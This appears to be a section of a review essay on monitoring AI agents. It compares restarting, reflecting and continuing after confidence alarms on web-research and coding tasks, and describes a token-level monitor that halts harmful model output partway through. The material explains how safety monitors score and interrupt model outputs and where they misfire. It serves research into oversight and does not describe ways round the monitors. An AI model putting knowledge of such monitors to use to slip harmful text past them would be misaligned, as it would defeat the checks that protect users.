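Li and colleagues found in their web-research experiments that confidence predicts failure well only at the end of a run. They compared restarting after completion with Zhang and colleagues' reflection, using confidence thresholds of 0.9 for restarts and 0.8 for reflection, and allowed up to ten attempts. They counted every step, including reflections and all the steps of repeated attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate with both models tested, on all three question sets. Its accuracy kept rising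 as they allowed more attempts.

The break-even condition helps explain the result. At the higher threshold, 88% of the end-of-run alarms were correct, so restarting would help even if it were seven times as likely to ruin a right answer as to fix a wrong one. Halfway through the run, at the threshold used for reflection, 68% were correct, so the limit on that ratio drops to about two. Restarting after completion also keeps the first answer as a fallback.

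The comparison leaves the question open for other kinds of work. An agent that has already sent an email or changed a customer's booking can't simply start again. Letting each attempt finish also makes the user wait longer. For coding, where early confidence is somewhat more informative, Li and colleagues tested whether it predicted failure but not whether intervening helped.

### A bad run or a hard task?

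Restarting an unfinished run raises the success rate only when the run is more likely to fail than a new attempt at the same task. Even with an alarm that is right 90% of the time, restarting gains nothing if the alarm fires only on tasks that the agent fails 90% of the time.

Alarms on coding agents seem to have this problem. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three causes of failure. If most models fail the task, the sensible response is to stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, the task needs a stronger one. A retry is likely to help only if a capable model had a bad run.

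Researchers trained monitors on partial runs by seven models, each of which attempted 500 software problems once. The monitors predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models failed the same problem had an AUROC of 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for the problem's difficulty and the model's identity, the monitors did not measurably improve the prediction.

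Retries could still help, because outcomes can vary between runs of the same model on the same problem. In separate data with repeated attempts by two older Llama models, this run-to-run variation accounted for 42% of the total variation in outcomes. But the alarms don't identify the runs that a retry would fix.

Handing the task to another model has a similar weakness. Shi and Assunção found that choosing a model for each problem in advance added 0.4 percentage points over always using the single best model, a gain indistinguishable from zero. Giving every failed problem to the same second model added 6.9 points, but that assumes the system knows exactly which attempts failed. This gain came from a second attempt rather than from matching models to problems.

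*Continue or Restart?* (2026) replayed 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents under token limits. In 216 of 224 configurations, letting the agent continue solved more problems at a lower average cost than restarting from scratch. Among repeated attempts at the same task, early predictions of failure were about as accurate as guessing.

A restart can do better if it keeps the agent's earlier work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) uses an alarm to stop a coding agent, then starts a new attempt with the earlier code changes still in place. This raised success rates by 3.0 to 5.2 percentage points across three models. According to Shi and Assunção, restarting from scratch after the same kind of alarm added only 0.2 points. Keeping the changes used more tokens, but a false alarm no longer destroyed a nearly finished solution.

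The alarm can also save money by permanently stopping the runs it flags. With Gemini 3 Flash, it saved 16% of all tokens at a 5% false-alarm rate and 37% at a 25% rate. A simple rule based on the run's duration saved 12% at the 5% rate. For an agent that normally succeeds on 70% of tasks, stopping 5% of the runs that would have succeeded would lower the success rate by 3.5 percentage points, and stopping 25% would lower it by 17.5.

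### Stopping harmful output

Stopping the model makes more sense when the output itself is the harm, because the model doesn't have to recover for the intervention to work. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor that scores each token as the model writes it. The system stops the answer once the monitor has flagged a set number of tokens as harmful.

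The largest version of the monitor, with 7 billion parameters, stopped 97.2% of harmful answers and 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, it stopped a harmful answer after processing 18% of it. Harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the answers, so stopping that early would keep most of them from the user. Some harmful text may already have appeared by then, so this is failure detection rather than early warning.

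Training on partial answers made a large difference. An ordinary classifier of the same size, trained on complete answers and then applied to unfinished ones, stopped 98.4% of the harmful answers but also 37% of the harmless ones.

If harmful answers were rare, say one in 1,000, even the better monitor would stop about 23 harmless answers for every harmful one. Stopping answers would then be worthwhile only if letting a harmful answer through were at least 23 times as bad as interrupting a harmless one. The true ratio might be lower, because over a third of the harmless answers in the dataset were responses to harmful prompts, which are probably harder to judge than responses to ordinary prompts.

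Operators can adjust this balance by changing the number of flagged tokens required. As the researchers raised that number from its lowest setting, precision on their data rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99% to 91%. They suggest a low number for children's services and a higher one for customer support, where interruptions would annoy users more.
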